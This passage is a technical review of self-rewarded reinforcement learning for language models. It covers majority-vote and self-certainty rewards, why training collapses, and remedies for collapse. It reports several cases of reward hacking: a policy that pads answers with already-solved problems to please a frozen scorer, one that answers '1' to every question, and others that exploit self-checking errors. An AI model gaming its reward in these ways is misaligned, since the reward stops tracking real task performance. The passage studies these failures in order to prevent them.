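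The policy learns from the difference in reward between the answers. In the three-sample vote, a response with answer A earns the reward if at least one of the other two samples agrees, which has probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. A response with answer B earns it with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The difference is 0.2, or 2p − 1 for a general probability p. If z is the logit of A, so that p = σ(z), the average update to z is proportional to

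F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

as Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives. F is zero at a tie, positive when A leads and negative when B leads, so any small lead grows. This is a reinforcing loop of the kind that a lower learning rate delays but cannot stop.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse repeated rounds in which the policy maximises the vote reward minus β times its divergence from the previous round's policy. The best policy in each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.80 after one round and 0.92 after two. If the majority answer never changes and every update makes some progress, the probability of that answer converges to 1. In a test, they trained separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority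 answer's share started between 7% and 15% and exceeded 98% after 50 updates.

In theory, a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model would limit this growth, because the odds could then rise by a factor of e^(1/β) only once. But Shafayat and colleagues use β = 0.001, which makes the factor e^1000, so the limit has no practical effect.

Training of this kind mostly makes the model more certain of what it already prefers. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for certainty. In 22 cases, the correctness of the model's most probable response did not change. In the other three, it went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. Accuracy on new problems can still improve, because a general increase in certainty helps wherever the model's best-supported answer is correct. When the researchers trained on six problems for which the most rewarded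 response was usually wrong, the model learned to solve two other problems that it had got wrong before.

### Why a frozen scorer failed and frozen labels worked

Two studies from 2025 seem to give opposite advice about freezing the source of the reward. Zhao and colleagues compared self-certainty computed by the current policy with self-certainty computed by a frozen copy of the starting model. Training with the current policy as scorer stayed stable. With the frozen scorer, the policy began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers around the 100th update. Its responses suddenly became much longer, and its accuracy collapsed. The added problem raised the reward because self-certainty is an average over tokens and easy text scores high. For example, if the 100 tokens of an answer average 20 and 100 added tokens average 30, the whole response scores 25.

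Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, and rewarded answers that matched the majority of the model's own answers. Its accuracy on three other tests at first rose about as fast as with correct labels, but it peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every question with 1, surrounded by incoherent text. Its training reward had jumped because identical answers always agree. The researchers then held the vote only once, using the starting model, and stored the winning answers as labels. Training on these was stable and reached a similar accuracy.

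| | Zhao and colleagues | Shafayat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Self-certainty | Agreement with the majority answer |
| Responses per update | 224 | 512 |
| Reward from the current policy | Stable in this test | Collapse after a peak at 400 to 600 updates |
| Reward from the starting model | Exploited around update 100 | Stable |

A frozen scorer gives a number to any text, so a policy can learn to write text that the scorer overrates. A stored label is a single answer to one question, so adding easy text to a response does not make its answer match. Giving the same answer to every question also earns little reward. If the most common stored label belongs to 5% of the questions, a model that always gives that answer earns 0.05 on average, whereas it would earn 1 if the labels came from the current policy's votes. The drawback of stored labels is that wrong ones are not corrected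 during training.

Training can fail even when the labels are fixed. He et al. sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 questions, then made 1,024 updates using only these responses and their original votes. The vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero. Shafayat et al. sampled new responses throughout training, so the failure may come from reusing old responses rather than from the fixed labels.

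The length of training explains more of the disagreement than the table suggests. Intuitor's main runs lasted 58 updates for the smaller models and 117 for the larger ones. Zhao and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model using votes as the reward. It scored 63.6% on MATH500, a mathematics test, the same as with rewards based on correct answers and slightly better than the 61.2% with self-certainty. The vote reward therefore worked as well in their short run as it did for Shafayat and colleagues early in training. A self-certainty run that is still stable shortly after update 100 might also collapse later.

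Some of Intuitor's runs failed even though the current policy computed the reward. The original recipe led to a severe collapse when applied to larger models. The 7-billion-parameter model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training made this worse. The frozen scorer had rewarded much the same behaviour. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more responses per question stabilised training. With the original learning rate, the 7-billion-parameter model improved briefly and then declined.

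The difference in batch size probably matters less. In Ding's simulations, using 16 times as many questions per update only roughly doubled the number of training problems needed for a collapse.

### Longer runs and a different task

He et al. tested whether better training settings could make rewards computed from a model's own outputs work for longer. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on DAPO with five such rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. Accuracy rose and then fell in nearly every case. Even when they combined the most stable settings, training collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or about four passes through the data.

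The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Majority vote or self-certainty | Slow decline, without a collapse in the first pass |
| Probability of the whole response | Responses that are too short |
| Low average entropy, or high average log-probability, per token | Repetitive text |

A reward based on a response's probability favours short responses, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but repeated text raises the average because it is easy to predict. Zhao and colleagues found that rewarding low entropy made a small model produce the same character whatever the question, and that rewarding total log-probability made responses shrink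 rapidly.

The starting model also affects when training collapses. He and colleagues trained seven models on majority votes with settings chosen to speed up the collapse. Depending on the model, it took between 14 and 195 updates for fewer than 1% of the rewards to match those from correct labels. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers, so the researchers propose using the time to collapse as a low-compute test for choosing which model to train.

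The clearest evidence against relying on a scorer that is updated during training comes from programming. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems and compared four certainty rewards, all computed from the current policy, with a reward for passing test cases.

By update 100, average responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 with the certainty rewards, and to about 5,300 with test cases. The models trained with certainty rewards had become more certain but used far fewer words associated with reasoning. The model trained with the best certainty reward scored 16.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, after 30 updates and then declined. Training with test cases gave 15.4% after 100 updates. With self-certainty, the score had fallen to 9.3%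 by update 200. Updating the scorer along with the policy did not prevent the collapse.

The same reward had made responses longer in several of Intuitor's experiments. The starting models may explain the difference. Jin and colleagues used a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, so it could avoid uncertain steps by shortening them. Intuitor's small base models wrote little such reasoning to begin with. Intuitor also penalized moving away from the starting model during training, while Jin and colleagues did not.

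Even the early gains do not always carry over to later training. Jin and colleagues found no significant benefit from starting ordinary training at a self-certainty checkpoint. In mathematics, however, Zhao and colleagues reported 67.2% on MATH500 after one pass with self-certainty and then one with correct answers, compared with 64.4% after two passes with correct answers.

### Why collapse needs many problems

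A model can become certain of wrong answers without giving the same answer to every question, so the feedback on a single question does not explain why different questions would converge on one answer. It also does not explain the results of He and colleagues, who varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384 while keeping the number of updates at 600. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems under three random seeds and got the same result.

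Training on a small set of problems was safe even when the model's majority answers were wrong. The researchers selected 32 problems that the starting model's majority answer got wrong. After 100 updates, all the majority answers were still wrong, yet accuracy on two other tests had improved. The researchers suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally. After 600 updates on 32 problems, the model had diverged from the starting model about half as much as it did with 512 problems.

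Ding explains the effect of size by a competition between weights that affect one question and weights that affect all of them. In the model, each of N questions has two possible answers, + and −, and question i has the logit

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i belongs to that question alone and v is shared. For example, v could represent a general preference for one answer. The constant λ sets how strongly v affects each question. The derivation, for votes among three samples, runs as follows:

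1. Each question appears in only a fraction of the updates, so u_i receives 1/N of the training. The shared weight v receives training from every question. With a learning rate η, the logits therefore change at the rate dz_i/dt = (η/N)F(z_i) + ηλ²⟨F⟩, where ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all questions.
2. Suppose half the questions have the logit a and the other half −a. Their pushes on v cancel, so ⟨F⟩ = 0 and each question settles on its own answer.
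3. Now let noise shift all logits by a small amount w. The average becomes ½[F(a + w) + F(−a + w)], which is approximately F′(a)w, so the shift grows at the rate ηλ²F′(a).
4. F′(a) is positive only if a is below ln(2 + √3), or about 1.32. This corresponds to a probability of 0.79 for the preferred answer. A common shift therefore grows while the questions are undecided and shrinks once they are not.
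5. Meanwhile, the questions become more decided at the rate da/dt = (η/N)F(a). Dividing the two rates and integrating up to a = 1.32 gives the total growth of the shift, e^Λ, where Λ = λ²N ln[F*/F(a)]. Here a is the starting value and F* ≈ 0.096 is the value of F at 1.32.
6. Training collapses if this growth makes the initial noise δ large enough to reverse the questions that prefer the other answer. The critical number of questions is therefore about N_c = ln(1/δ)/(λ² ln[F*/F(a)]).

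With more questions, each one takes longer to settle, so the common shift has more time to grow. If λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the model starts with a probability of 0.62 for its preferred answers. The shift then grows by a factor of 1.9 with 128 questions and about 190 with 1,024. Ding's simulations suggest that collapse begins at about Λ = 2.64, which corresponds to a threshold of 514 questions. In simulations with these values, the threshold was about 536. Above it, the reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the same as guessing.

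The learning rate η multiplies both processes and cancels out of Λ. A lower rate reduces the noise, but this affects the threshold only logarithmically. Initial confidence has a much larger effect. In the simulations, questions that started with confidence above 1.32 never collapsed together, however many there were.

This may explain a result that the number of problems alone cannot. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, and accuracy did not collapse in three passes, even though training on far fewer problems, 512, led to collapse in the other study. The result was the same whether they chose the problems by the starting model's accuracy or by how often its answers agreed, and the second method does not require knowing the correct answers.

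Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to decide which half of a six-digit sequence has the larger sum. One version subtracts the network's output for the same sequence with its halves swapped, so a change that moves all outputs equally cancels out. This version never collapsed, but nearly every run did when Ding added a strong enough shared bias. This supports the claim that collapse requires weights that push all answers the same way.

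The theory is less useful for predicting whether a particular network will collapse. Simulations based on measurements of each network before training predicted the more common outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. For one network, the measurements implied no growth, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test pretrained language models, in which many shared weights may interact and change during training.

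### Can a slower teacher prevent collapse?

Ding's model also suggests why stored labels were stable. Take two questions to which the model answers + with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose that noise shifts these to 0.69 and 0.5. With votes from the current policy, the average push is

½[F₁ + F₂] = ½[0.082 + 0] = 0.041

so both questions move further toward +. With stored labels of + and −, each push has the size p(1 − p) and points toward the label. The average is then

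½[0.213 − 0.25] = −0.018

and the common shift shrinks. This happens for any number of questions, as long as the labels are balanced and the model leans toward them.

An intermediate option is to take the votes from a teacher whose weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights. For a single question, this slows the feedback but doesn't stop it. A delayed copy had the same effect in the earlier reinforcing loop.

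With many questions, a copy of the model that updates slowly enough could make a lasting difference. If the copy hardly changes while the model settles on an answer to each question, it works like a set of stored labels. By the time it catches up, the model may be too certain of its answers for a shift shared across questions to grow. A copy that changes faster than the model settles works much like the current policy. Either way, once both the model and the copy have collapsed, the model still receives the full reward, so the reward doesn't push it to change back.

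A short experiment could easily make such a copy look safer than it is. With τ = 0.999, the copy still consists mostly of the starting weights after 500 updates, about when votes from the current policy led to collapse on DAPO. A stable run of that length would mainly confirm that a nearly frozen teacher works. To show that a moving teacher prevents collapse, the experiment would have to run for several thousand updates and include a comparison with stored labels.

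Co-rewarding changes the questions put to the vote. In the version that He and colleagues describe, the system adds the results of two votes, one on the original question and one on a rephrased version:

r(y) = 1[y matches the first majority] + 1[y matches the second majority]

where each term is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An answer that depends on the exact wording may lose part of the reward. But a model that gives the same answer to every question still earns the maximum of 2, so the second vote can discourage some errors without removing the reward for complete collapse.

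A more direct remedy is to reward variety across questions. Ding adds a bonus that is highest when the two answers are equally common in each batch. In the simulations, a bonus weight above ½ prevented collapse. In the Transformer, the bonus kept the answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the task. The bonus would also be unsuitable if one answer were correct much more often than the other.

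Early stopping is simpler. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy on several tests peaked at nearly the same training update, and that correct labels for 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, were enough to locate the peak. Stopping there preserves the gains made so far but does not allow training to continue.

Continued improvement may require a judgement more reliable than the model's certainty. He and colleagues tried this with a number puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The model checked its own solutions in response to a separate prompt, and the result became its reward. The accuracy of these rewards fell at around update 200, when the policy seemed to exploit mistakes in the checking, but then recovered. The true success rate kept rising. A base model improved with only one of two checking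 prompts, while a model already trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.
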